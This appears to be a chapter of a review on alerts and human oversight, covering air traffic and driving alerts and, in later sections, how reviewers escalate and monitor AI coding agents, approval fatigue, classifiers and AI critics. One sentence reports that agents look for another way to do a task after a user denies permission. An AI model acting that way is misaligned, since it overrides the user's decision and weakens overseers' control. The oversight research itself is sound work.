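The greater danger is that controllers stop paying attention to the alerts. Of 26 controllers who answered a survey, 19 said they analyzed an alert before acknowledging it, and seven said they inhibited the alerts because there were so many. Ten felt that false alerts made them less aware of the traffic. There were two true alerts in 11 months, so most of these controllers had probably never seen a true one.

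The study didn't include controllers who had no alert, so it can't show whether having the alert was better than having none. No incident occurred, and Diack and colleagues suggest that controllers were relying on other, more accurate warnings. They recommend aligning the two position signals, which would have removed 258 false alarms and kept both true ones. Raising the threshold could not have guaranteed keeping both. Even with the signals aligned, 55 of the remaining 57 alerts would have been false.

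An earlier field study in the United States found little harm from false alerts. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues analyzed aircraft tracks around 495 conflict alerts, 45% of which were false. Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that they ignored true ones or responded to them more slowly. Often they had changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They were already watching the traffic, so they could judge most alerts against what they knew. The result may not apply in West Africa, where nearly all the alerts were false.

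A warning system can't help people if they switch it off because of nuisance alerts, which are correct by the system's settings but call for no action. On August 6, 1997, Korean Air Flight 801 hit a hill while approaching the airport in Guam, and 228 of the 254 people on board died. Guam had a system to warn controllers when an aircraft was dangerously low, but the Federal Aviation Administration had inhibited it within 54 nautical miles of the radar because of nuisance alerts.

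The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report (2000) attributes the crash mainly to the crew's handling of the approach and lists the inhibited warning as a contributing factor. With its original settings, the system would have alerted the controller about a minute before the crash. Inhibiting the warning removed a chance to prevent the crash, though the controller would still have had to notice the alert and warn the crew in time for them to climb.

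### Predicting when an automated driver will fail

The driver of a partly automated car supervises only one process but may have to take over within seconds. Such a driver could benefit from an alert about trouble with the automation itself, as distinct from a hazard on the road.

Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, built an early version. They had about 150,000 video sequences from a car in Switzerland, along with the human driver's steering and speed, and divided them into three equal sets. Their method had four steps:

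1. Train a driving model on the first set to predict the human driver's steering angle and speed from the video.
2. Run the model on the second set. Label a scene "hazardous" if the model's steering or speed differs from the human driver's by more than a chosen amount at any time in the next two seconds, and "safe" if it does not.
3. Train a second network to predict these labels from the video and the car's recent steering and speed.
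4. Test both networks on the third set.

The second step needs new videos because the model's failures on the examples it learned from would be too rare and too easy.

Hecker and colleagues then imagined a car that hands a fixed share of the driving to a person. They compared handing over in the scenes with the highest predicted risk to handing over at regular intervals. They report the results as percentage gains in safety. The table converts these gains into the share of failures left, assuming that halving the failures is a 100% gain.

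| Share of driving handed over | Regular intervals | Predicted failures, strict definition (5° or 2 km/h) | Predicted failures, loose definition (10° or 5 km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 84% | 59% |
| 25% | 75% | 63% | 30% |
| 40% | 60% | 44% | 13% |

The predictor was much better at finding large errors than small ones. Hecker and colleagues suspect that random variation in the recordings influenced the labels too much under the strict definition.

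These figures are an upper limit on the benefit, because the test involved no drivers and counts every scene handed to a person as safe. A real driver, who might be reading, would have at most two seconds to look up, understand the situation and take control. Hecker and colleagues acknowledge that this problem grows as automation improves, because a driver who rarely has to intervene gets bored.

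Some of the "failures" were also not dangerous. The model's output often differed from the human driver's actions at intersections, partly because the model had no information about where the driver was going. Turning left when the owner wanted to go right is a mistake, but an alert about it does little to prevent accidents.

Hecker and colleagues' predictor used the same camera as the driving model, so glare or dirt on the lens could affect both. The later paper *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes software that compares several sources within a self-driving car's perception system, checking, for example, that a camera and a laser scanner detect the same obstacles. One version of the software looks for the smallest set of faults that would explain all the disagreements. If the camera disagrees with two other sources that agree with each other,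 a single camera fault is the simplest explanation.

Antonante and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator with Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system. The monitors usually took less than five milliseconds and, in realistic scenarios, gave enough notice to stop the car before an accident. That notice may be more useful for automatic braking than for alerting the driver, who has to understand the warning before acting on it.

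### Warning supervisors about their own instructions

Supervisors cause some of the failures in the systems they supervise. *An Alert-Generation Framework for Improving Resiliency in Human-Supervised, Multi-Agent Teams* (Al-Hussaini, Gregory and colleagues, 2019) presents alerts for people who send robots to explore a disaster area. The robots can communicate only near a few beacons, so the supervisor gives each robot a long list of conditional instructions and may not hear from it for some time.

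When a robot returns with new information, the software simulates the rest of the mission many times. It raises an alert if a problem occurs in more than a set share of the simulations. The supervisor chooses which problems to watch for, such as two robots failing to meet as planned, and sets the threshold for each. In one example, one robot's breakdown reduced another's chance of making its meeting by up to 41%, depending on when and where it happened. A supervisor under pressure could easily overlook that connection.

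In another example, a supervisor tells a robot to rescue any disabled robot nearby but forgets to exclude those it has already tried to help. If a rescue fails, the robot goes back to exploring, notices the same disabled robot and tries again, possibly over and over. This problem appeared in only about three of 20,000 simulations. To find such rare problems faster, the software forces the events that trigger them, such as a nearby breakdown, and then corrects for how unlikely those events are:

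chance of the problem = chance of the trigger × chance of the problem after the trigger

With this method, 500 simulations gave nearly the same estimate (0.00013, compared with 0.00015).

An alert about a cause can be worth having even if the cause rarely leads to harm. An alert that the robot will get stuck would almost always be false, because getting stuck is so unlikely. But an alert that the instructions contain a mistake would be true, and the supervisor could correct the mistake with a few words before the robot leaves.

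The software can sometimes prove without simulations that something will not happen. For example, if a robot's remaining instructions never send it back to an area, it can't rescue another robot there. An alert based on such a proof is never a false alarm as long as the software has the right instructions and positions.

Al-Hussaini and colleagues tested their system only in simulation and left testing with human supervisors to future work. The study of robot-team supervisors described earlier provides the best evidence that such alerts help people.

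### Escalating an agent's actions

AI coding agents can run commands, delete files and publish software. To prevent harm, developers often make an agent escalate certain actions, which means it pauses until a person approves or rejects them. An escalated action can't do harm while it waits, so the reviewer has time to think, unlike the driver of an automated car.

The simplest system asks the reviewer about every action. In signal detection terms, its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 1, so its alerts don't direct attention to the dangerous actions. A more selective system uses a guard, software that estimates each action's risk and escalates those above a threshold. Actions below the threshold go ahead without review, so the reviewer can't detect the guard's misses, as with the X-ray aid that hid images it judged safe.

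Without a limit on the reviewer's attention, a lower threshold could only catch more dangerous actions. But people get tired. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first C reviews. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each review, until it reaches 20%:

reliability at review ℓ = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

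In an invented example with C = 25, an agent takes 100 actions, 20 of them dangerous. The guard ranks the actions imperfectly by risk, and the dangerous ones it escalates are spread evenly through the reviewer's queue.

| Actions escalated | Dangerous actions among them | Share of these the reviewer catches | Dangerous actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 13 | 100% | 13 |
| 50 | 18 | 87% | 16 |
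| 100 | 20 | 56% | 11 |

Escalating 50 actions instead of 25 tires the reviewer somewhat but shows them five more dangerous actions. Escalating all 100 adds only two more dangerous actions and 48 harmless ones, which take attention the reviewer needs for the other 18 dangerous actions.

Turan applied the model to 125 coding-agent actions, most of them chosen because they were hard to judge. He labeled 83 as needing approval or blocking. Simple rules and a language model scored each action's risk. Turan then simulated different thresholds for reviewers with different capacities.

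| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through | If every action is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, escalating 64% of actions instead of all of them would stop about 12 more of the 83 dangerous ones.

Turan's simulation used scored data and no human reviewers. Its finding that safety peaks below full escalation depends on assuming that reviewers tire as they review more. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect and never recovers from fatigue, even after a break. Two-thirds of the actions in the test were dangerous. Dangerous actions are much rarer in ordinary work, so a guard there should probably escalate far fewer than 64% of actions.

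Turan also ran an analysis that ignores reviewer fatigue and treats wrongly allowing one of the worst actions as 50 times as bad as escalating a safe one. Under those assumptions, the best policy was to escalate almost everything. A designer who weighs misses against false alarms but ignores fatigue could therefore choose a threshold that lets more harm through.

Reviewers may also disagree about which actions are dangerous. Turan had a language model label the actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. Their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers might disagree more or less, but a guard that warns too often for one developer could warn too rarely for another.

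### How carefully people review an agent's requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users by default to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites an earlier figure of 93%.

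A high approval rate isn't by itself evidence of carelessness. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. Testing whether reviewers are paying attention requires showing them commands they should reject.

Anthropic tested how well people catch dangerous commands, according to the website Hyrax. Testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its performance did not decline during a session.

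The decline fits Turan's assumption that reviewers tire, but his model greatly overestimates how well they perform at first. If even a fresh reviewer catches only one dangerous command in six, fatigue does not explain most of the misses. Sending reviewers fewer requests might not help much unless they also read the remaining ones more carefully.

Still, the requests were useful when the same person is compared with and without the alert, because they stopped about one in seven dangerous commands that would otherwise have run immediately. They were much less effective than the classifier. If the testers' misses were unrelated to the classifier's, having testers check everything the classifier allowed would raise the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89% to only about 90.5%.

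The comparison comes from a company that sells the product and had decided to make the classifier the default. It also covers only dangerous commands, and a classifier that blocked everything would catch 100% of those, so false alarms matter too. Anthropic says its automatic mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, and infers that they read plans carefully but approve individual commands by reflex. That may be right, but people have more reasons to reject a plan than a command. They may prefer a different approach to the task, but few have a preference about how to list the files in a folder.

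Smaller studies suggest reasons for the lack of care. Only three of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to make the requests go away. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar requests, particularly when they were rushed. The paper warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust. A guard that learned from them would escalate fewer and fewer requests simply because the reviewer was tired.

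Even an attentive user may be unable to judge an agent's request for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request gave too little information because it showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions.

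Experienced users often stop reviewing individual actions. According to Resilient Cyber, new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by the time they have completed 750 sessions. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data showing that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They may have switched from checking every action to monitoring the whole task, which is closer to what a pipeline controller does, though how well this works depends on whether they are really paying attention.

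### Watching an agent while it works

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. The developers restricted the agents in advance, planned tasks with them and reviewed the results, but rarely monitored the agents at work. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning as it ran, and those who did only glanced at it. The developers noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a task taking unusually long.

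This choice was partly sensible, because the work was split into small tasks that agents finished quickly, so the developers could check the results afterward. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers, like the researchers, worked at Microsoft. People who now leave agents running for hours have more to lose by waiting until the end to check.

These developers hardly watched during a run, so an alert could not have made them much less watchful. Almost any true alert would have helped if it came early enough and did not interrupt them too often. The *CURA* monitor described at the start rarely raised false alarms, so it would suit them better than a request before every command.

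Supervisors might also have plenty of time to act on an alert. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The typical error occurred in the first fifth of the run and became visible after about another two-thirds of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of these no agent acted on it. A language model did the tracing, so individual judgments may be wrong, although the researchers compared some of them with human labels.

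An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the failed runs, but no response removed the error. The sample overstates how often flagged errors go uncorrected, because it contains only failures. Runs in which an agent noticed and corrected an error probably succeeded, so the study did not include them.

Supervisors also find it difficult to correct an agent mid-task. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent did not get back on track after new directions, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Others said they had to review all of the code again after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else. Rejecting an action may not be enough either, because agents look for another way to do the task when a user denies permission, according to *Let the Agent Do It?*.

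Going back to an earlier version helps only if the error is in something the supervisor can restore. Wang and colleagues estimate that restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. The supervisor may also lack the authority to fix the problem. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), points out that when agents from different organizations interact, failures can arise that no single organization's controls can address.

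Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that, over time, supervising agents weakens the skills that supervision requires, because people who no longer do the work themselves lose practice and lose track of what is happening. After an alert, such a person may know that something is wrong with the code but no longer understand it well enough to find the mistake. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating supervisors, training them to recognize fatigue and preserving their skills in the underlying work. Their position paper does not test whether these measures improve the response to alerts.

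### Spending the reviewer's attention

When reviewers can handle only a limited number of requests, designers can remove the least important ones. Anthropic reports that requests fell by 84% when Claude Code could act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area where its commands can't affect the rest of the computer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which cites this figure, notes that the method depends on setting up the sandbox correctly. If the remaining 16% were the riskiest requests, a much larger share of what reviewers saw would deserve attention than before.

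Users can also give permission for a limited set of actions, such as changing files in one folder, so that the agent asks again only when it goes beyond that limit. Participants using the system in *Options, Not Clicks* granted lasting permissions 3.5 times as often as with an ordinary system, but each permission covered much less. Narrower permissions make the "Always Allow" habit less dangerous without requiring people to give it up. They do not help when an agent stays within its permissions but does more than the user asked, a problem that participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described.

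A classifier can instead decide most cases and leave the rest to a person. In Claude Code's automatic mode, if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. The user then gets an alert that something unusual is happening, rather than a long series of routine requests.

A reviewer's capacity varies with whatever else they are doing, but these designs all treat it as fixed. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes adjusting the threshold to the workload of a sailor who monitors a submarine's computer network alongside other duties. The software would estimate workload from information the submarine already records, such as its depth, the number of nearby ships and how often it has changed course.

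The software would hold back minor alerts when the sailor is busy and escalate weaker evidence when the submarine is exchanging data with the outside, since an attack is more likely then. For instance, the alert threshold would rise during torpedo evasion with no outside connection and fall during a routine communications session. Setting the threshold is hard when the submarine is near the surface in a crowded passage, where the sailor is busiest and an intrusion would do the most damage. The software would then have to prioritize alerts by their importance and by whether anyone on shore could help.

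Conklin and colleagues have not tested this on people, and they present the link between these measurements and the quality of human review as a hypothesis. They also recognize that hiding more alerts when people are busy could teach them to stop looking. Their design therefore records every alert it handles without the sailor and regularly makes the sailor review a sample.

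## Alerts during exchanges between a person and an AI system

When a person and an AI system take turns working on something, the person is already looking at it when an alert appears, unlike a supervisor whose attention is on another robot. This makes an alert attached to one sentence of a report easy to notice and locate. The person can also ask for sources or calculations before deciding whether the alert is correct.

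### What another turn is worth

The chance of repairing a missed error in a later turn makes an alert less valuable, but it also makes a bad alert less harmful. Suppose later turns repair a share r of the errors that the person misses at first. Then

errors avoided in the end = (1 − r) × extra errors detected at first

In the worked example, the watchful person missed 30 of 100 events alone and 15 with the alert. If later turns corrected half of the misses in both cases, 15 errors would remain without the alert and 7.5 with it. The alert would then prevent 7.5 errors instead of 15, and each prevented error would take 74 checks instead of 37. For the person who detected 12 fewer events with the alert than alone, the alert would add six errors instead of 12.

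This calculation assumes that the alert doesn't affect r, but it may. Suppose an alert adds no immediate detections but prompts people to ask another question, which raises r from 0.2 to 0.5. Of 30 missed errors, 15 would then remain instead of 24. The absence of an alert could lower r if it leads people to accept a reply they would otherwise have questioned.

Extra turns also help less when the person keeps missing the same errors. If the person found half of the remaining errors on each rereading, three rereadings would reduce 30 errors to about four. But if the person lacked the knowledge to recognize 20 of the 30, about 21 would remain.

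Correcting an error in a later turn can't prevent harm once someone has acted on it, such as by sending an email or paying an invoice. Repair also becomes harder when later turns build on the mistake. Suppose an AI system uses the wrong exchange rate in a travel budget. If the person notices in the next turn, they can fix it by correcting one number. If they notice ten turns later, they may have already chosen a hotel and a length of stay based on that rate, and they have to work out which decisions to reconsider. The errors in Wang and colleagues' failed agent runs typically became apparent after a similarly long delay.

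### Showing advice only when it is likely to help

One way to use an exchange is to let the person answer first and then decide whether to show them advice. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested this with predictions about criminal defendants. Participants estimated the risk that a defendant released before trial would violate the terms of release. The procedure had four steps:

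1. The participant reads a description of the defendant and estimates the risk.
2. An algorithm makes its own estimate.
3. A second model uses the description and both estimates to predict whether the algorithm's estimate is the more accurate one.
4. If so, the participant sees the algorithm's estimate and may revise their own. If not, the participant's estimate stands.

The second model was trained on 6,250 earlier predictions by 250 people. Noti and Chen then ran an experiment with 1,096 people recruited online, who each judged 50 defendants. Some participants got no advice, while others always got it, got it at random or got it only when the second model recommended it. A final group got advice only when the algorithm was in fact more accurate, which no real system could know in advance.

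In the table, a miss is a defendant who violated the terms but whose risk the participant estimated at 30% or less. A false alarm is a defendant who complied but whose risk the participant estimated at more than 30%. The score is one minus the average squared error, so a perfect score is 1.

| Advice shown | Score | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 36% | 53% |
| Always | 0.770 | 42% | 38% |
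| At random | 0.755 | 44% | 39% |
| When the second model expects it to help | 0.781 | 51% | 23% |
| Only when the algorithm is more accurate | 0.825 | 38% | 20% |

Selective advice gave the best score of any feasible method. The rates in the table imply that participants' d′ was about 0.3 without advice, 0.5 when they always got it and 0.7 when they got it selectively. The scores are still modest. If 30% of defendants violated their terms, as in the data behind the algorithm, someone who answered "30%" every time would score about 0.79.

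Selective advice also led to the most misses, because participants rated fewer defendants as high risk. Among 100 defendants, 30 of them violators, it would lead to about five more misses and about 21 fewer false alarms than no advice. That is an improvement unless a miss is more than about 4.6 times as bad as a false alarm. A designer who cares mainly about misses would have to train the second model to reduce them, instead of to predict which estimate is more accurate.

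Because participants had to commit to an estimate first, they could not skip a case and wait to see whether advice appeared. There was also no sign that they put less effort into their first estimates. With selective advice, 62% of first estimates were at least as accurate as the algorithm's, compared with 52% in the group without advice.

Participants also paid more attention to advice when it was rare. They adopted the algorithm's exact estimate 74% of the time when advice was selective and 31% when it always appeared. This could be because selective advice was more often worth following, but among participants who got advice at random, those who happened to get less were also somewhat more likely to follow it.

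### What to show before the advice

A person who answers before seeing an AI system's recommendation needs enough information to form a judgment. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) reports two experiments, with 90 people each, that varied this information. Participants decided whether to land a probe on Mars, saw an AI system's recommendation and could then change their minds.

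All participants saw six charts of the proposed trajectory, which showed measures such as the probe's speed and heating. Some only looked at the charts, and others had to rate each one as good, bad or uncertain. Before the charts, some participants saw the conditions for the landing, including the weather and the positions of navigation satellites.

The AI was always right in the first experiment and right 60% of the time in the second. In the second, participants who had seen the landing conditions agreed with wrong recommendations significantly less often, though they still accepted about 40% of them. Rating the charts had no significant effect on final decisions or on awareness, which the researchers measured by how often participants and the AI independently reached the same decision. With the unreliable AI, the averages were better for participants who rated the charts, but these participants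 tended to find the task more demanding and frustrating.

These results favor giving people independent information about the situation over making them work through the details of a suggestion. However, Srivastava and colleagues designed the AI to fail in particular weather, and the information participants saw included the weather. In most real tasks, nobody knows in advance which information will expose the AI's errors.

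### Marking the doubtful parts

A long answer may contain one wrong date or one faulty line of code. An alert about the whole answer leaves the person to search for the error, so some systems highlight the parts most likely to be wrong.

The simplest method highlights words that the language model generated with low probability. But an improbable word isn't necessarily an error. A variable could have many equally good names, for example, so any one of them may be improbable. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared this method with highlighting the code that programmers were most likely to change. Thirty programmers each corrected three pieces of AI-written code, with up to ten minutes for each piece.

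| | No highlights | Low-probability code highlighted | Code likely to need changes highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Average share of tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |

Programmers were significantly faster with the second kind of highlighting than with the first, but the difference from no highlighting was not quite significant. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The second kind also relied on information that an ordinary tool would lack, because the researchers had other programmers correct the same code and highlighted the parts that at least four out of six had changed.

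The experiment provides no clear evidence that highlighting makes people complacent about the rest of the code. Programmers with the better highlights left 87% of the unmarked code unchanged, and the published averages imply that programmers without highlights left about the same share of that code unchanged. Programmers without highlights left 79% of all code unchanged, but comparing that figure with the 87% is misleading because the unmarked code contained fewer errors.

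Readers of ordinary text may be more vulnerable, since they can't run tests on it. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, asked 18 people to check AI-written articles before passing them to a teammate. Participants could make only five checks per article. One version labeled each sentence's estimated support as low, medium or high. The other listed specific doubtful points in order of priority, with a reason for each doubt and a suggested way to check it.

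With the list, participants wasted an average of 0.13 of their five checks on correct statements, compared with 1.75 with the labels. They also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. They were right about the statements they checked 73% of the time with the list and 63% with the labels, but the difference was not significant. Six participants worried that the list broke up their reading or narrowed their attention, and one admitted not reading the unmarked text very carefully. Everyone had some form of alert, so the study can't show whether either version was better than no alert.

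*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents another highlighting method, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unmarked text. Such methods often generate several answers to the same question and mark the claims that vary between them. A false claim that the model repeats in every answer therefore gets no mark, and readers may be less careful with it than with errors that vary.

Highlights can also show people evidence instead of uncertainty. *HoT* (2025) highlights the facts in a question that support an AI system's answer, and people checked answers faster with these highlights. It cites earlier research in which poor highlights made people less accurate.

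### AI critics

A highlight shows where an error might be, but the person still has to work out what is wrong. An AI critic is a model that reads another model's output and describes possible errors to a human reviewer. OpenAI developed an early one, CriticGPT, for the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers during training. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company built and tested it.

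Contractors inserted subtle bugs into AI-written code and wrote down what they had changed. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained the critic to write critiques that would rank highly. Because the contractors knew about at least one real bug, they could tell whether a critique had found it.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs inserted into code than contractors working alone, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred AI-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints far more often than people did.

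McAleese and colleagues could adjust the critic to make more or fewer comments. When it made more, it found more real bugs but also reported more that did not exist, as happens when a designer lowers an alert's threshold. The researchers did not know which balance would be best for training ChatGPT.

In another test, contractors started with the critic's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. Their reviews were more thorough than those of contractors working alone. They caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer invented ones, though still more than contractors without the critic. They often deleted comments but less often added their own, so they seem to have helped mainly by filtering out false alarms, and may have found few of the bugs that the critic missed.

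The critic also found problems in answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When it criticized such an answer, a second contractor who saw the criticism lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without a critic, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to 6% of answers rated flawless. Because the 24% includes only answers that the critic had singled out, the comparison doesn't show that reading a critique makes a reviewer four times as likely to notice a problem.

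McAleese and colleagues tested mostly short pieces of code, and deliberately inserted bugs differ from the mistakes a model makes naturally. CriticGPT, the critic they tested, was a version of GPT-4, so the share of bugs it caught is a poor guide to what current models can do. The study is still evidence that reviewers can filter out some, but not all, of a critic's false alarms.

### How much an alert needs to spell out

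People who have already discussed a problem can refer to it in a few words. Alerts could be shortened in the same way, but the listener might misunderstand them. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, tested shortened alerts with 114 people who monitored four simulated drones. The drones' 24 readings changed every 2.25 seconds, and three or four problems arose in each 17-second scene. Participants were told about some of the problems in a briefing beforehand.

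One assistant announced problems in full, in the order they arose, until it ran out of speaking time. The other used a model of what the participant knew. If the participant's briefing had mentioned which drone's battery would fail, it might announce only "battery low" and use the time saved for a less expected problem.

| Problems covered by the briefing | Detected with full alerts | Detected with adapted alerts |
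|---|---|---|
| 30% | 74.5% | 86.0% |
| 75% | 82.4% | 85.7% |

The difference was significant only when the briefing covered few problems. Participants understood most of the shortened alerts. Their first click afterward was correct 93% of the time, compared with 29% for someone guessing from the words alone. They took about 0.6 seconds longer to respond after the end of a shortened alert than after a full one, but the shortened alerts ended 1.1 seconds sooner.

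Much of the benefit probably came from the choice of problems to announce. Late in each scene, participants detected 47% of problems with the first assistant, which announced none, and 90% with the adaptive assistant, which announced 83%. Das and colleagues varied the wording, timing and choice of alerts together, so how much the wording contributed is unknown. The experiment also had no group without alerts.

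The adaptive assistant had accurate information about what each participant knew, because the researchers had written the briefings. A real system would have to guess. A wrong guess would do little harm in a conversation, where the person can ask which battery is meant. It could lead to the loss of a drone if the person has only a few seconds to act.

### Do later turns repair missed errors?

A later turn corrects an error only if the person has a reason to question the reply and the next reply is better. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) measured how often people ask again. Participants compared pairs of cars by the ratio of cargo space to length, using an ordinary search engine or a search tool based on a language model. On four routine comparisons, both groups were right more than 90% of the time. The researchers chose the fifth because the model tended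 to give the wrong cargo space for one car. On that comparison, 93% of participants using the search engine chose correctly, compared with 47% of those using the AI tool.

These participants could have asked the AI tool again, but none who received a wrong figure did, even though the figure was implausibly small for a large car. They rated the tool as reliable as the other group rated the search engine.

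In a second experiment with 120 people, some participants saw a figure in red when the model had given that figure a probability of 50% or less. On the difficult comparison, 26% of participants without highlighting chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red highlights and 58% of those who also saw high-probability figures in green.

The improvement came largely from follow-up questions. Among participants who had asked for the whole comparison at once, 15 of 31 with highlights asked a meaningful follow-up question on the difficult task, compared with two of 19 without. On an earlier task, where the tool's answers were mostly right, five of 24 participants with highlights did so. The highlights therefore prompted people to ask again mainly when there was something to correct, but about half of those who saw them on the difficult task still accepted the first answer.

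This is good evidence that an alert can lead to repair, but the experiment made repair easy. The researchers supplied the model with the correct measurements for every query except the first on the difficult task. Anyone who asked again was therefore likely to get a correct answer, which an ordinary AI system might not give. The experiments also used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and newer models may make such mistakes less often.

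*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) provides evidence on how well a model corrects an error after someone points it out. In one test, the researchers planted errors in AI-written answers. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, corrected 91% of them when a comment identified the problem without giving the answer, and 82% without a comment. A language model wrote the comments, so the test doesn't show how often real users would notice the errors or describe them clearly. Planted errors may also be easier for a model to correct than its own.

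As a rough illustration, suppose people questioned 48% of highlighted errors, as in the car experiment, and a model then corrected 91% of those. About 44% of the errors would be corrected. If people questioned only two in 19, as they did without highlights, about 10% would be corrected. The rates come from different tasks and models, so neither result is an estimate for real work, but they suggest that more errors remain because people don't question them than because the model fails to correct them.

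None of these experiments followed a missed error through a long exchange in which later work built on it. People can inspect an agent's work and still miss its silent defects, as in *Looks Fine to Me*. The claim that people will catch missed errors in later turns is therefore mostly an assumption, except where an alert gives them a reason to ask again. Before using this claim to justify a higher alert threshold, designers should measure how often their own users go back and correct unflagged errors.

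## Detection tasks in which one miss is costly

People who screen luggage for weapons or medical scans for cancer usually get no later chance to correct a miss. Whether an alert for such tasks has to catch nearly everything to be useful depends on how the harm from separate misses combines.

### When losses add up and when one miss is final

In the worked example, an alert raised the share of events that a watchful person detected from 0.70 to 0.85. Suppose the events are cancers in different patients. A miss may be final for that patient, but the value of finding one patient's cancer doesn't depend on what happens to the others. The total loss is therefore the sum of the individual losses, and the alert halves it by reducing missed cancers from 30 in every 100 to 15.

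Now suppose that the events are faults in an explosives factory, and that any undetected fault would destroy it. The factory survives only if the person detects every fault. If they detect a share d of faults, and each miss is independent of the others, then for n faults

chance of no misses = dⁿ

| Share of faults detected | Misses per 100 faults | Chance of detecting all of 20 faults | First missed fault, on average |
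|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 30 | 0.08% | 3rd |
| 0.85 | 15 | 3.9% | 7th |
| 0.99 | 1 | 82% | 100th |

If the factory has 20 faults, it will almost certainly blow up with or without the alert. For a 90% chance of survival, the person would have to detect about 99.5% of faults. The alert still helps because it doubles the average number of faults before the disaster, which may give the owners time to install something better. If the factory has only one fault, the alert halves the chance of disaster, from 30% to 15%.

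The formula is too pessimistic if misses share a cause. Suppose 15% of factories have a broken sensor that misses every fault, while sensors in the rest miss none. The average detection rate is again 0.85, but 85% of the factories survive. Shared causes are more dangerous when someone is trying to avoid detection, because a smuggler who finds a weakness can use it again.

### A detector acting alone and a second look

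When a detector acts alone, nobody corrects its misses. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, give the example of a self-driving car that may crash because its camera software misses an object ahead. They propose a monitor that learns the conditions in which the software makes mistakes, such as certain kinds of weather, lighting or street, and expresses them as rules people can read. The car can then avoid relying on the software in those conditions.

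This makes the car safer but less available. A car that refused to drive in any rain, for example, would avoid some accidents but be unusable for many journeys. On the driving data that Salvi and colleagues used, their monitor improved safety more than earlier monitors did while keeping the car available. But the monitor only predicts when the camera software is unreliable and does not look for objects the software missed. If the software misses a pedestrian in conditions that the monitor considers safe, the monitor will not detect the pedestrian either.

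An alert does give a second chance to catch an event when a person is also looking. The table assumes a detector with a hit rate of 0.90 and the watchful person from the worked example, who detects 95% of events when the alert sounds and 70% when it is silent.

| Arrangement | Events detected per 100 | Chance of detecting all of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 70 | 0.08% |
| Detector alone | 90 | 12% |
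| Person judges each alert and searches when it is silent | 92.5 | 21% |
| Every alert leads to action, and the person searches when it is silent | 97 | 54% |

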